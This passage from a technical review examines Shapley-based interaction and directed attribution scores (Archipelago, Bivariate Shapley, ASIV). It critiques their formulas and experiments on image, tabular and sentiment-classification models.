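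The main objection to marginal replacement is that it tests the model on combinations that hardly ever occur. In the example with ρ = 0.8, keeping x = 1 and drawing y at random gives a y below −1 about 16% of the time, compared with about 0.1% among real cases with x = 1. The training data contain almost no such cases, so they barely constrain the model's behaviour there, but that behaviour still affects the score. Enouen and Liu prefer conditional replacement for this reason. Their example is a model that predicts tree species from altitude and soil, where some soils occur only at high altitudes.

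Conditional replacement spreads credit to any feature correlated with a useful one. In a test by Fumagalli and colleagues with four features that all had correlations of 0.9, a feature with no role in the target had as large a standalone effect as the three that mattered. Conditional replacement also requires an estimate of the conditional distribution, and errors in that estimate affect the score.

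A fixed or marginal baseline is usually better for determining which feature dominates a model's prediction, since a feature that the model ignores can't dominate its output. A conditional baseline is suited to questions about information, such as whether knowing the altitude makes the soil type unnecessary.

Some methods, such as *SAILS* (2026), partly avoid this choice. SAILS fits simpler models to the model's local effects to look for interactions, rather than computing a Shapley score. In the paper's simulations, it correctly classified a noise feature as non-interacting even though that feature was strongly correlated with the one under study. Interactions among more than two features slightly increased its false positive rate.

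Correlation also makes single-feature scores, which are needed to judge dominance, less stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that in 68% of 77 public datasets, retraining the same model with a different random seed could reverse the order of features in a SHAP ranking. Sampling adds to this instability. In one test of a neural network in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), the top-ranked feature changed between repeated SHAP runs for 54.8% of instances. Both figures are for single-feature values, so they don't show how often pair scores change.

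### Importance and attribution

A pair score can be correct for the chosen game and still mislead if people read it as the pair's contribution to the prediction. *How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) uses the review "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", which a model classifies as negative. "Bad" and "awful" both lower the output, but their effects overlap, so their second difference is positive. Shapley–Taylor therefore gives the pair a positive score, which a reader may take to mean that "bad" and "awful" made the review more positive.

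Tsang and colleagues conclude that an interaction's importance differs from its attribution. Importance is how far the features' combined effect departs from the sum of their separate effects, and attribution is how much the features together change the output. Their framework, Archipelago, measures the two separately.

To find interactions, it calculates a pair's second difference twice, with all other features present and with all of them removed. It squares both results before averaging them, so opposite signs can't cancel. In the game with m(1, 2) = 1 and m(1, 2, 3) = −2, the pair (1, 2) scores (1 + 1)/2 = 1 instead of 0. Archipelago then merges overlapping pairs into separate groups. The attribution of a group I is its effect when everything else is at a fixed baseline:

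$$\varphi(I) = v(I) - v(\varnothing).$$

The two fully overlapping features in the earlier example had an interaction of +0.6, but their attribution is −0.6. The attributions of all groups sum to v(N) − v(∅) as long as features in different groups don't interact.

Archipelago is fast because it checks only two contexts, but it can miss interactions that appear only in contexts between them. If m(1, 2, 3) = 1 and m(1, 2, 3, 4) = −1, features 1 and 2 interact only when feature 3 is present and feature 4 is absent, so Archipelago gives the pair a score of 0. It would still put them in one group here, because both interact with feature 4. Tsang and colleagues assume that such mixed cases are unlikely, since a blank word shouldn't take part in a special interaction with real ones. When they tested a text model and an image model, adding the second context changed the list of strongest pairs considerably,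 while adding a third changed it much less. This supports using two contexts, and also shows how much a real model's interactions can depend on which other features are present.

In a synthetic test with 40 features, Archipelago's detector ranked the interacting pairs perfectly on all four functions. On three of them, the Shapley interaction index did no better than chance, scoring 0.50 to 0.51 where 1 is perfect. These functions were designed to suit the detector's two contexts. Each of the three contains a rule that depends on whether 20 features all have particular values. On the first of the three, the exact Shapley interaction index would be at least 2/19 for every interacting pair and 0 for all others, so it would also rank the pairs perfectly. Computing exact scores would have required about a trillion model evaluations, so the test used an approximation, and the poor result reflects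 that approximation more than the index.

For attribution, Tsang and colleagues compared the most extreme 10% of scores at each end with human labels. They used people's sentiment ratings of phrases for the text model, and labels of image segments for the image model:

| Method | Correlation with phrase ratings | Agreement with segment labels (0.5 is chance) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Archipelago's attribution | 0.836 | 0.919 |
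| Integrated Gradients, a single-feature method | 0.737 | 0.786 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0.286 | 0.626 |
| Shapley interaction index | −0.018 | 0.530 |

These results show that a pair score is a poor measure of what a phrase contributes. They don't show that it measures the interaction badly, because people rated how positive or negative each phrase was, not how much its words changed one another's effect. If a model added up the sentiment of each word, every interaction would correctly be 0, even for a strongly worded phrase. Integrated Gradients does well here even though it doesn't score interactions.

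Archipelago's attribution also includes the separate effects of the group's members, so a high value doesn't by itself indicate an interaction. It doesn't show which member dominates either. The earlier games "A stronger", "B stronger" and "Equal" all have an attribution of 0.9 for the pair, because the formula doesn't use v(A) or v(B).

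## Can a directed score show which feature dominates?

A directed score depends on the order of the two features, so the score of A given B can differ from the score of B given A. Masoomi and colleagues presented one such score, Bivariate Shapley, at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2022. They designed it to detect cases where one feature cancels another's influence but not the reverse, as with "worst" and "surprisingly" in their film review example.

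### What a feature earns after another has arrived

To score feature i given feature j, the method changes the game. It keeps v(S) for every set S that contains j and puts 0 in place of v(S) for every other set. The directed score, written D(i | j) here, is i's Shapley value in the changed game. Sets without j are worth 0 with or without i, so they drop out:

$$D(i \mid j) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\},\ j \in S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

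The ordinary Shapley value of i includes these terms with the same weights, plus the terms for sets without j. So D(i | j) is the part of i's Shapley value that comes from orders in which j precedes i. One of the paper's two algorithms uses this by drawing random orders, measuring i's contribution in each, and adding it to the score of i given j for every j that came earlier. A single run therefore gives the Shapley values and all the directed scores, although the directed scores need twice as many samples for the same accuracy.

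Since j comes before i in half of all orders, the weights sum to 1/2, and D is half of an average contribution. In the earlier game where A is stronger, A adds 0.8 once B is present and B adds 0.3 once A is present, so D(A | B) = 0.4 and D(B | A) = 0.15. The other two-feature games work the same way:

| Game | v(A) | v(B) | v(A, B) | Interaction | D(A given B) | D(B given A) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
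| A stronger | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| B stronger | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| A removes B's effect | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Each removes the other's effect | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| A acts like "not" | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.25 | 0 |
| No interaction | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

The directed scores distinguish games that share an interaction score, including the OR and AND rules, which both had an interaction of −0.25. Under the OR rule with both inputs high, both directed scores are 0. Under the AND rule with only x₁ high, the score for x₁ given x₂ is 0, but the score for x₂ given x₁ is (0 − 0.5)/2 = −0.25, which shows that x₂ removes the effect of x₁ and not the reverse.

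### What the direction measures

It would be natural to read the difference between D(i | j) and D(j | i) as a sign that i and j affect each other unequally. Some algebra shows that it isn't one. Let R be any set that contains neither feature. Every set in the formula for D(i | j) is some R with j added, and every set in the formula for D(j | i) is some R with i added. Both have |R| + 1 members, so they get the same weight, w(R) = (|R| + 1)!(n − |R| − 2)!/n!:

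$$D(i \mid j) = \sum_R w(R)\,\bigl[v(R \cup \{i,j\}) - v(R \cup \{j\})\bigr],$$

$$D(j \mid i) = \sum_R w(R)\,\bigl[v(R \cup \{i,j\}) - v(R \cup \{i\})\bigr].$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$D(i \mid j) - D(j \mid i) = \sum_R w(R)\,\bigl[v(R \cup \{i\}) - v(R \cup \{j\})\bigr].$$

The output with both features present, v(R ∪ {i, j}), has cancelled, and there is no second difference without it. The remaining gap is the difference between what i adds to R when j is absent and what j adds to R when i is absent. Changing v(R ∪ {i, j}) would therefore change the interaction between i and j but not this gap.

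In the table, the gap is 0.25 in both games. It is half of 0.6 − 0.1 in the first, where A is stronger, and half of 0.9 − 0.4 in the second, where A removes B's effect. But A's presence triples B's contribution in the first game and reduces it to zero in the second.

The same comparison determines which feature has the larger Shapley value:

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_R \frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(R \cup \{i\}) - v(R \cup \{j\})\bigr].$$

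The directed gap multiplies each of these weights by (|R| + 1)/n, so larger sets count for relatively more. With two features, the directed gap is always half of the Shapley gap. With three, the factor is 1/3 when the third feature is absent and 2/3 when it is present, so the two gaps can have opposite signs. If i adds 0.6 more than j without the third feature and 0.4 less with it, the Shapley gap is 0.1 and the directed gap is about −0.03. The direction therefore carries some information that the Shapley values lack, but this information is about which feature adds more to larger sets, not about how i and j affect each other.

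A related problem is that a directed score includes the feature's own effect. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, work this out for the model x₁ + x₁x₂² with a baseline of zero. The score of x₁ given x₂ is (x₁ + I)/2, and the score of x₂ given x₁ is I/2, where I is the interaction x₁x₂². The first score includes half of x₁'s own effect even if I is 0. The last row of the table shows scores of 0.3 and 0.05 in a purely additive game. A nonzero directed score therefore doesn't by itself show that features interact, since a linear model can produce one too.

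Subtracting each feature's own effect also removes the direction. When A is stronger, the orderings where A comes before B contribute 0.3 to A's Shapley value, and those where A comes after B contribute 0.4. For B, the orderings where it comes before A contribute 0.05, and those where it comes after A contribute 0.15. The increase is 0.1 for both features, which is half of the interaction.

The useful information is in the two scores themselves, read together with the Shapley values. If B has an effect without A and D(B | A) is 0, then B's effect disappears, at least on average, once A is present. In the game modelled on "not", this correctly identifies A as the feature that removes the other's effect. The gap between the scores in that game, −0.25 − 0 = −0.25, points to B instead, because B has the larger effect of its own. Which feature is dominant therefore depends on whether the reader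 means the one that removes the other's effect or the one with the larger effect of its own.

### The graph of a film review

Masoomi and colleagues draw the directed scores as a graph. An arrow from i to j has the weight D(j | i), the influence j keeps when i is present. A missing arrow means j keeps no influence when i is present.

In "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful", the most influential words by ordinary Shapley values are "awful", "worst" and "surprisingly". The value of "surprisingly" is negative, meaning that it pushes the model towards a positive classification. Masoomi and colleagues call this misleading because the graph has no arrow to "surprisingly" from either "worst" or "awful". They take the lack of an arrow in either direction between "worst" and "awful" to mean that those two words are interchangeable. "The" and "movie" have Shapley values of zero, and arrows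 lead from them to the influential words but not back.

The paper calls feature i directionally redundant with respect to j if D(i | j) = 0, and calls the two mutually redundant if D(j | i) = 0 as well. By the algebra above, the gap between mutually redundant features is also 0, so their separate effects balance on the weighted average. That fits near-synonyms like "worst" and "awful".

A second graph, the redundancy graph, records only these zeros. It has an arrow from i to j if j is redundant given i. Because the scores are estimates, Masoomi and colleagues count any score within 10⁻⁵ of zero as zero. They look for groups in which arrows lead from every feature to every other, directly or through other members, and treat the features in each group as interchangeable.

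They rank features by applying PageRank to the first graph. Google used this algorithm to rank web pages by following links at random. Here, a random walker usually follows an arrow, chosen with probability proportional to its weight, and sometimes jumps to any feature. Features that keep their influence when others are present have heavier incoming arrows, so the walker visits them more often.

PageRank can't use negative weights, so the method first replaces each score x with ln(1 + eˣ). This makes the ranking less directional than the graph suggests. A score of 0 becomes about 0.69, so arrows missing from the graph get a positive weight. If the output is a probability, every directed score lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the converted weights lie between 0.47 and 0.97. PageRank's random walk can then move from any feature to any other with fairly similar probabilities. A word with negative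 scores, like "surprisingly", will also generally rank below a word with no effect.

With weights this similar, a feature's rank depends mostly on the total weight of its incoming arrows. Before the conversion, that total is

$$\sum_{j \neq i} D(i \mid j) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} |S|\,\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

because each set S appears once for every feature in it. This is a single-feature score, the Shapley formula with extra weight on larger sets. In the three-feature game used to compare the indices, the totals are 0.95, 0.45 and 0.2 and the Shapley values are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.1, which gives the same order.

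### When a zero doesn't mean redundancy

A directed score of 0 can have several causes. "The" scores 0 given "worst" because it never had any influence to lose, while "surprisingly" scores 0 because "worst" removed its influence. The first case is easy to spot from the Shapley values, which cover feature i's contributions both before and after feature j is added. A score of 0 also doesn't show whether j replaced i's effect or blocked it, a difference that Oh's labels "redundant" and "gated" are meant to capture. Under the AND rule, for example, x₁ counts as directionally redundant given a low x₂, even though x₂ doesn't replace x₁'s effect.

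D can also be zero because effects cancel, since it is an average over sets. For example, a game with three features could have v(B) = 2, v(A, C) = 1, v(A, B, C) = 1 and a value of 0 for every other set. C then lowers the output by 2 when only B is present and raises it by 1 when both A and B are present. These contexts have weights of 1/6 and 1/3, so D(C | B) = −2/6 + 1/3 = 0. C is therefore redundant given B by definition, even though it changes the output in every context that contains B.

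This game also violates transitivity, a property that Masoomi and colleagues want redundancy to have. If "awful" makes "bad" redundant and "bad" makes "terrible" redundant, we would expect "awful" to make "terrible" redundant. Here C is redundant given B, and B is redundant given A because adding B changes nothing once A is present. But C is not redundant given A, because it adds 1 whenever A is present, which gives D(C | A) = 1/6 + 1/3 = 0.5.

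The paper does prove that redundancy is transitive, but under conditions this game doesn't meet. Suppose that i never changes the output by more than ε when j is present, and that k never changes it by more than δ when i is present. Now add k to a set that contains j but not i. The same result comes from adding i first, then k, and then taking i away again. Those steps change the output by at most ε, δ and ε, so k changes it by at most 2ε + δ, and D(k | j) is at most half of that. (The printed bound has a factor of d!/2, where d is the number of features, but the weights in the formula sum to 1/2.)

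The theorem limits the largest change in any context, whereas redundancy only requires the average change to be 0. Masoomi and colleagues connect the two by assuming a monotone game, in which adding a feature never lowers the output. No contribution can then be negative, so an average of 0 forces every contribution to be 0. However, the probability a model gives to a class is generally not monotone. In the paper's example, "Surprisingly" has a negative Shapley value, so it must lower the output in at least one context.

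Even with monotonicity, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the groups found in the experiments are interchangeable, because the method accepts scores that are only close to zero. With 20 features, some contexts have a weight of only about one in 1.8 million. A feature could change a probability from 0 to 1 in such a context and add far less than 10⁻⁵ to the score. Whether the groups are interchangeable therefore has to be tested empirically.

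### Does masking redundant features leave predictions alone?

Masoomi and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets, using up to 500 test samples from each. Four were CIFAR10 photographs, MNIST handwritten digits, IMDB film reviews, and the activity of 1,077 genes, used to predict whether a person smokes. For the three tabular datasets, the task was to predict income from 12 features (Census), divorce from 54 survey answers (Divorce), or whether someone has used LSD from their use of six other drugs (Drug). For images, the features were small patches of neighbouring pixels.

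In the main test of direction, they masked all the features at the receiving end of the redundancy graph, which the method classifies as redundant. In a separate run, they masked the features at the other end, which make the rest redundant. The accuracy figures reach 100% even where the model's test accuracy is lower (85.3% on Drug), so these figures must measure how often the model's prediction stayed the same after masking.

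| Dataset | Redundant features masked | Predictions kept | Other features masked | Predictions kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genes | 1.5% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR10 | 6.2% | 94.6% | 93.8% | 15.0% |
| MNIST | 77.7% | 100% | 22.3% | 13.4% |
| IMDB | 3.5% | 100% | 96.5% | 54.0% |
| Census | 23.8% | 100% | 76.2% | 82.0% |
| Divorce | 22.2% | 100% | 77.8% | 51.5% |
| Drug | 43.5% | 100% | 56.5% | 48.5% |

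The IMDB test compares masking 3.5% of the words with masking 96.5% of them. Almost any method would look good on that test, and it had no control that masked the same number of words at random. The gene and CIFAR10 results have the same weakness. On CIFAR10, masking the supposedly redundant 6.2% of patches changed 5.4% of predictions. In a different test, masking the 10% of patches with the lowest scores in the paper's own PageRank ranking changed only 0.6% of predictions.

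The MNIST result is much stronger, because masking more than three quarters of the patches changed no predictions and masking the rest changed most of them. On Drug, the two sets of masked features are similar in size, so the number of masked features can't explain that result either.

However, both results may have more to do with irrelevant features than with one feature removing another's effect. Masoomi and colleagues masked image patches by setting their pixels to zero, but the background of an MNIST digit is already black, so masking a background patch probably changes nothing, whatever else is in the image. In Drug, the features record whether a person has used each drug, and the baseline is again zero, so masking a drug that the person never used should change nothing. Features like these get a directed score of 0 given every other feature. This correctly shows that the model can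 do without them, but plain Shapley values would identify them too.

The results also depend on the estimation method. A faster version, which fits a regression to sampled subsets, classed only 13.6% of MNIST patches as redundant instead of 77.7%, probably because the first algorithm gives a background patch exactly 0, while the regression leaves small errors that exceed 10⁻⁵. On all five datasets with two classes, both versions kept the same share of predictions after masking the other features, even though the share of IMDB words masked fell from 96.5% to 76.3%. One would expect this if the model had so little information left that it returned a default class.

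The paper also compares directed scores with symmetric ones, namely the Shapley interaction index, Shapley–Taylor, and Shapley excess (a pair's value when the two features enter as one, minus their separate Shapley values). The researchers used each score to find groups of mutually redundant features, then masked random members of each group until one was left. The masking had little effect on predictions when the groups came from directed scores, and more when they came from symmetric scores. The researchers conclude that direction is critical for finding redundancy.

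That conclusion doesn't follow, because they ran the same algorithm on the symmetric scores, and it treats a score near zero as a sign of redundancy. For a symmetric index, a score of zero usually means that the features act independently. In the table of two-feature games, the redundant pair, in which each feature removes the other's effect, has an interaction of −0.4, and the additive pair has 0. The algorithm would therefore miss the redundant pair and group the additive one, even though masking a feature in an additive pair removes that feature's whole effect. A fair test would look for negative interactions about as large as the features' own effects.

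### Rankings that match plain Shapley values

The ranking test masked the lowest-ranked half of the features and recorded how many predictions stayed the same:

| Dataset | Directed scores with PageRank | Plain Shapley values | Shapley interaction index with PageRank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genes | 100% | 100% | 68.3% |
| CIFAR10 | 93.0% | 92.4% | 32.8% |
| MNIST | 100% | 100% | 62.8% |
| IMDB | 100% | 100% | 64.4% |
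| Census | 96.8% | 96.8% | 94.8% |
| Divorce | 100% | 100% | 58.8% |
| Drug | 99.2% | 99.2% | 77.1% |

The directed scores beat the Shapley interaction index on every dataset, by a wide margin on most, but they barely differ from plain Shapley values. In a second test, the researchers added or removed features in order of rank and measured the area under the curve of the model's output. The directed and plain Shapley rankings gave the same area to two decimal places on all 14 results.

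The algebra explains both findings. The total weight of a feature's incoming arrows is a reweighted Shapley value, so a ranking based on it should resemble the Shapley ranking. A ranking built only from symmetric pair scores leaves out each feature's own effect, but someone who uses a symmetric index normally has the single-feature scores as well, and with those the advantage disappears. (The estimates also differed in quality. For Shapley–Taylor, for example, the researchers used 200 samples per pair, compared with 1,000 for the directed scores.)

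They also averaged the gene model's directed scores separately over smokers and non-smokers, ranked the genes in each group, and checked the rankings against known gene sets. One set, related to immune cells called macrophages, was statistically significant. This is plausible because smoking affects these cells, but the same set appeared in both groups, and the paper doesn't report whether plain Shapley values would have found it.

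None of these experiments tests the most distinctive claim, that the method can identify which of two features removes the other's effect. Testing it would require models in which one feature is known to remove the other's effect but not the reverse, and a count of how often the score is zero in the correct direction.

### Direction from inside the model

To build directed scores, Baniecki and colleagues instead start with any method that gives feature i an attribution and measure how that attribution changes as other features become available. They treat this as a new game in which the other features are the players and i's attribution is the payoff, and they define the influence of j on i as j's Shapley value in that game. Feature i is always present, and its attribution when all other features are masked counts as its individual effect, so the directed scores don't include that effect.

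If the attribution is a Shapley value, the directed score is symmetric, because two features always change each other's Shapley values equally. Each direction gets half of the pair's Shapley–Taylor score. For the model x₁ + x₁x₂², each direction gets I/2.

Gradients measure how the output responds to small changes in an input, and attributions based on them can give a different score for each direction of influence. When each input is multiplied by its gradient, the influence of x₂ on x₁'s attribution is I, and the influence of x₁ on x₂'s attribution is 2I. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from the baseline to the input, gives I/3 and 2I/3. The asymmetry comes from the square on x₂, which cannot be detected in the present-or-absent game, as in the earlier comparison of x₁x₂ with x₁²x₂. The scores show which input the interaction is more sensitive to, but neither input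 removes the other's effect here.

Baniecki and colleagues also applied the approach to Gemma 3, a language model, using an attribution method that traces relevance backwards through the network. For a prompt about a chest scan, they report that "pulmonary" gets more attribution when "embolism" is present, while removing "pulmonary" would raise the attribution of "embolism". The scores in the two directions have opposite signs, which can't happen with Shapley values. They describe this analysis as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts, and it includes no independent check of which word dominates. If the attribution method itself treats two words unequally, the directed scores will reflect that too, even if the model's output doesn't depend on the words in that way.

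## What do the experiments on text models show?

The main published evidence that symmetric scores hide an imbalance between words comes from Lu and colleagues. They propose a directed score, the asymmetric Shapley interaction value (ASIV), meant to measure one word's influence when another is present. In their tests on sentiment classifiers, ASIV found influential words better than five existing methods. However, the formula in the paper gives the same value in both directions, so direction can't explain the improvement unless the code computes something different from that formula.

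### Deleting the most influential words

The researchers trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to label reviews as positive or negative. The reviews came from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences averaging 19 words, and from Yelp-2, where reviews are much longer. They explained the models' predictions for 1,000 SST-2 reviews and 100 Yelp-2 reviews of under 100 words.

For each review, the researchers scored pairs of words and used PageRank to rank individual words from those scores. They then deleted the top 20% of words and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. A larger fall means the method had picked words that had more influence on the prediction.

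Of the five methods compared with ASIV, the Shapley interaction index, Bivariate Shapley and Archipelago also score pairs, while HEDGE and SOC rank words directly. HEDGE repeatedly splits a text where its parts interact least, and SOC scores a word while varying the words around it. The researchers ran ASIV with four baselines, which filled the gaps left by removed words with words from random training reviews, padding symbols, predictions from a general language model (conditional), or predictions from a language model trained on the same reviews (in-domain).

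| Method | SST-2, BERT | SST-2, RoBERTa | Yelp-2, BERT | Yelp-2, RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HEDGE | 0.0651 | 0.1262 | 0.0459 | 0.0218 |
| SOC | 0.0761 | 0.0682 | 0.0363 | 0.0549 |
| Archipelago | 0.1055 | 0.0808 | 0.0461 | 0.0356 |
| Bivariate Shapley | 0.0787 | 0.0916 | 0.0356 | 0.0162 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.0932 | 0.0845 | 0.0210 | 0.0266 |
| ASIV, random | 0.1929 | 0.4286 | 0.1151 | 0.1026 |
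| ASIV, padding | 0.1484 | 0.1659 | 0.1109 | 0.0608 |
| ASIV, conditional | 0.1558 | 0.3048 | 0.1158 | 0.1529 |
| ASIV, in-domain | 0.1555 | 0.2945 | 0.1209 | 0.1057 |

Every version of ASIV outperformed every competing method in all four columns. The widest margin was for RoBERTa on SST-2, where the probability fell by 0.0845 for the Shapley interaction index and by 0.1659 to 0.4286 for ASIV. ASIV also did better on a second measure, which masks the words instead of deleting them and averages the logarithm of the change. There, RoBERTa's typical probability for the predicted class fell to 24% of its original value with ASIV's random baseline and to 82% with the Shapley interaction index.

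The paper gives no error margins. With 1,000 reviews, the large gaps on SST-2 are unlikely to be due to chance, but some of the gaps on Yelp-2 could be, such as the 0.006 between padded ASIV and SOC on RoBERTa.

### The formula is symmetric

For word i when word j is present, the printed formula is

$$\phi_j(i) = \sum_{j \in S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Bigl(\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr] - \bigl[v(S \setminus \{j\} \cup \{i\}) - v(S \setminus \{j\})\bigr]\Bigr).$$

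The first bracket alone gives the Bivariate Shapley score. The second bracket subtracts what word i would have contributed without word j, which removes i's own effect. This is a reasonable goal because Bivariate Shapley can give nonzero scores to words that don't interact.

But it also removes the direction. Every set S in the sum contains j, so S can be written as R ∪ {j}, where R contains neither word. The formula then becomes

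$$\phi_j(i) = \sum_{R \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{(|R|+1)!\,(n-|R|-2)!}{n!}\,\Delta_{ij}v(R).$$

Swapping i and j doesn't change the second difference, and the weight depends only on the size of R. So φ_j(i) = φ_i(j) for every model, text and baseline. The same holds for groups of words, because the method treats each group as a single player.

In the three-feature game used to compare the indices, the pair (1, 2) scores (1/6)(0.3) + (1/3)(0.6) = 0.25 in both directions, and the other two pairs score 0.1.

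The paper also writes ASIV as an average over orders in which j comes before i. This version is also symmetric, but it is twice as large because the weights above sum to only 1/2. For pairs, it equals the chaining interaction index, which gives more weight to contexts in which many other words are present.

This derivation from the printed formula implies that any difference between the two directions comes from estimation error or from code that departs from the formula. Lu and colleagues have released their code, so one way to find out which would be to run it with many more samples and see whether the differences shrink.

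### One sentence, pair by pair

The paper prints full results for "you might not buy the ideas", which BERT classifies as negative. Here A is the first word of each pair and B the second:

| Pair | ASIV, A given B | ASIV, B given A | Bivariate Shapley, A given B | Bivariate Shapley, B given A | Shapley interaction index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| you, might | 0.0545 | 0.0107 | −0.0292 | −0.0028 | 0.0220 |
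| you, not | 0.0883 | 0.0989 | −0.0415 | −0.0119 | −0.0073 |
| you, buy | 0.0131 | 0.0418 | −0.0226 | −0.0263 | 0.0002 |
| you, the | 0.0167 | 0.0171 | −0.0189 | 0.0096 | 0.0078 |
| you, ideas | 0.0189 | −0.0214 | −0.0327 | 0.0039 | −0.0099 |
| might, not | 0.0149 | 0.0444 | −0.0203 | −0.0095 | −0.0152 |
| might, buy | 0.0256 | 0.0411 | −0.0061 | −0.0234 | −0.0292 |
| might, the | 0.0325 | 0.0378 | −0.0021 | −0.0101 | −0.0518 |
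| might, ideas | 0.0112 | −0.0287 | −0.0052 | −0.0023 | −0.0173 |
| not, buy | 0.0392 | 0.0814 | −0.0194 | −0.0248 | −0.0359 |
| not, the | 0.1045 | 0.1026 | 0.0093 | 0.0098 | −0.0046 |
| not, ideas | 0.1151 | 0.0712 | 0.0086 | −0.0037 | −0.0282 |
| buy, the | 0.0028 | −0.0558 | 0.0006 | 0.0045 | −0.0446 |
| buy, ideas | −0.0008 | −0.0353 | −0.0090 | −0.0088 | −0.0258 |
| the, ideas | −0.0233 | −0.0531 | 0.0099 | −0.0251 | −0.0230 |

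Lu and colleagues focus on the pairs with "not". ASIV gives "not" a score of 0.0444 when "might" is present, but gives "might" only 0.0149 when "not" is present. They find this sensible because "might" gives little indication of whether the review is negative. They also expect "buy" to score higher when "not" is present than "not" does when "buy" is present, since "not" modifies "buy".

The differences look more like noise. The largest in the sentence is for the pair "buy" and "the" (0.0028 against −0.0558), and in the paper's other printed example, "a waste of good performances", it is for "a" and "of". It is hard to see why either pair would have a strong direction.

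Random error could easily produce gaps this large. The root-mean-square gap between the two directions in the table is 0.033. Each ASIV score averages 500 samples, and each sample is a second difference of four probabilities, so it can range from −2 to 2. If single samples had a standard deviation of 0.5, chance alone would produce a root-mean-square gap of 0.032. Four unrelated outputs that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability would give a standard deviation of 1, so 0.5 is not an extreme assumption.

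If the code follows the formula, the two ASIV columns estimate the same number, and their average is a better estimate than either one alone. The four pairs with the highest averages all contain "not", so the word still stands out even though the averages don't show direction.

The linguistic argument for the directions isn't consistent either. In another example, the paper reports a stronger influence for "very" given "funny" than for "funny" given "very", and explains this by saying that "funny" modifies "very". In ordinary grammar, "very" modifies "funny", so the reasoning used for "not" and "buy" would predict the opposite.

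### Why did ASIV rank words better?

Extra sampling doesn't explain why ASIV did better. It used 500 samples for each direction, or 1,000 for each pair, the same as the Shapley interaction index. Bivariate Shapley used 1,000 for each direction, but each of its samples needs half as many model runs, so it ran the model as many times as ASIV did.

The baseline probably matters a lot. Changing only the baseline moved ASIV's result for RoBERTa on SST-2 from 0.1659 with padding to 0.4286. This change is over three times the gap between ASIV with padding and the Shapley interaction index. The paper's implementation notes give sample sizes for the Shapley interaction index and Bivariate Shapley but not their baselines. If the researchers used padding for those two methods, the fair comparison is with ASIV's 0.1659.

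PageRank is another possible cause, because it can't use negative weights. In the example sentence, 23 of the 30 ASIV scores are positive, but 12 of the 15 Shapley interaction scores are negative. For "the", the Shapley interaction scores sum to −0.1162. Dividing each score by this sum, without any conversion, would give a −7% probability of moving from "the" to "you". The probability of moving to "might" would be 45%, because the minus signs cancel.

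Lu and colleagues warn that negative scores could make a competing method's ranking misleading, but they describe no conversion like the one in the original Bivariate Shapley paper. This is a fault in how they used the scores, and it doesn't show that the scores are wrong about the interactions.

The printed Bivariate Shapley scores also look wrong. By its definition, all of a sentence's directed scores together must sum to

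$$\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\bigl(v(N) - \bar v_k\bigr),$$

where v̄ₖ is the average output when k words are kept. For "a waste of good performances" the printed scores sum to −0.31. BERT would therefore have to find the phrase more negative, by 0.08 on average, after some of its words had been replaced. A probability can't exceed 1, so this is impossible if BERT was more than about 92% sure that the full phrase was negative, as a well-trained classifier probably would be. The scores for "you might not buy the ideas" also have a negative sum, −0.30. An error in the comparison scores therefore seems likely.

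A further problem affects every ranking that uses only pair interactions. When scores are symmetric and positive, PageRank without random jumps ranks each word by the sum of its pair scores. For exact scores, these sums are easy to interpret:

- Under the Shapley interaction index, the sum is the word's in-context effect minus its standalone effect.
- Under ASIV, it is the word's in-context effect minus its Shapley value.

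Both sums subtract a word's own effect, but the change in output from deleting the word includes all of that effect. In the three-feature game, removing feature 1 from the full input lowers the output by 1.1, and removing feature 2 lowers it by 0.6. Yet the two features tie under both indices, with sums of 0.6 each under the Shapley interaction index and 0.35 under ASIV. A word like "awful", which is negative in almost any sentence, could therefore rank below a word that matters only in combination.

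A ranking by plain Shapley values is therefore the obvious control, but the 2023 paper doesn't include one. Lu's follow-up paper, *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, reports one for BERT on SST-2. Replacing the top 20% of words by plain Shapley value, with a random baseline, lowered the probability by 0.3884, compared with 0.1929 for the best ASIV result on the same model and dataset. On the logarithmic measure, the typical probability fell to 7% of its original value with plain Shapley values and to 58% with ASIV.

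The two experiments differ in some details, but these are unlikely to explain a twofold gap. Lu retrained BERT for the second paper, which replaces words with padding where the first deletes them, but it reports similar results for deletion. Plain Shapley values also needed far fewer model runs. At 100 samples per word, they take 3,800 runs for a 19-word review, while ASIV takes 684,000. The comparison covers only BERT, so ASIV's score of 0.4286 on RoBERTa might be more competitive.

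### Direction from a single word's average

*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* also defines a new form of asymmetric interaction, with directed scores that measure how one feature dominates another. Its main example is the review "plot is fun but confusing", which BERT classifies as negative. The Shapley interaction index is positive for "confusing" paired with either "plot" or "fun", although "fun" counts against a negative label. The paper takes this as a sign that "confusing" can dominate its interactions.

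The new definition measures contributions with pointwise mutual information. For word i and a set S of words already present, this simplifies to log p(y | S ∪ {i}) − log p(y | S), where y is the predicted class. So it is an ordinary contribution in a game whose output is the logarithm of the probability. The score of i when j is present is

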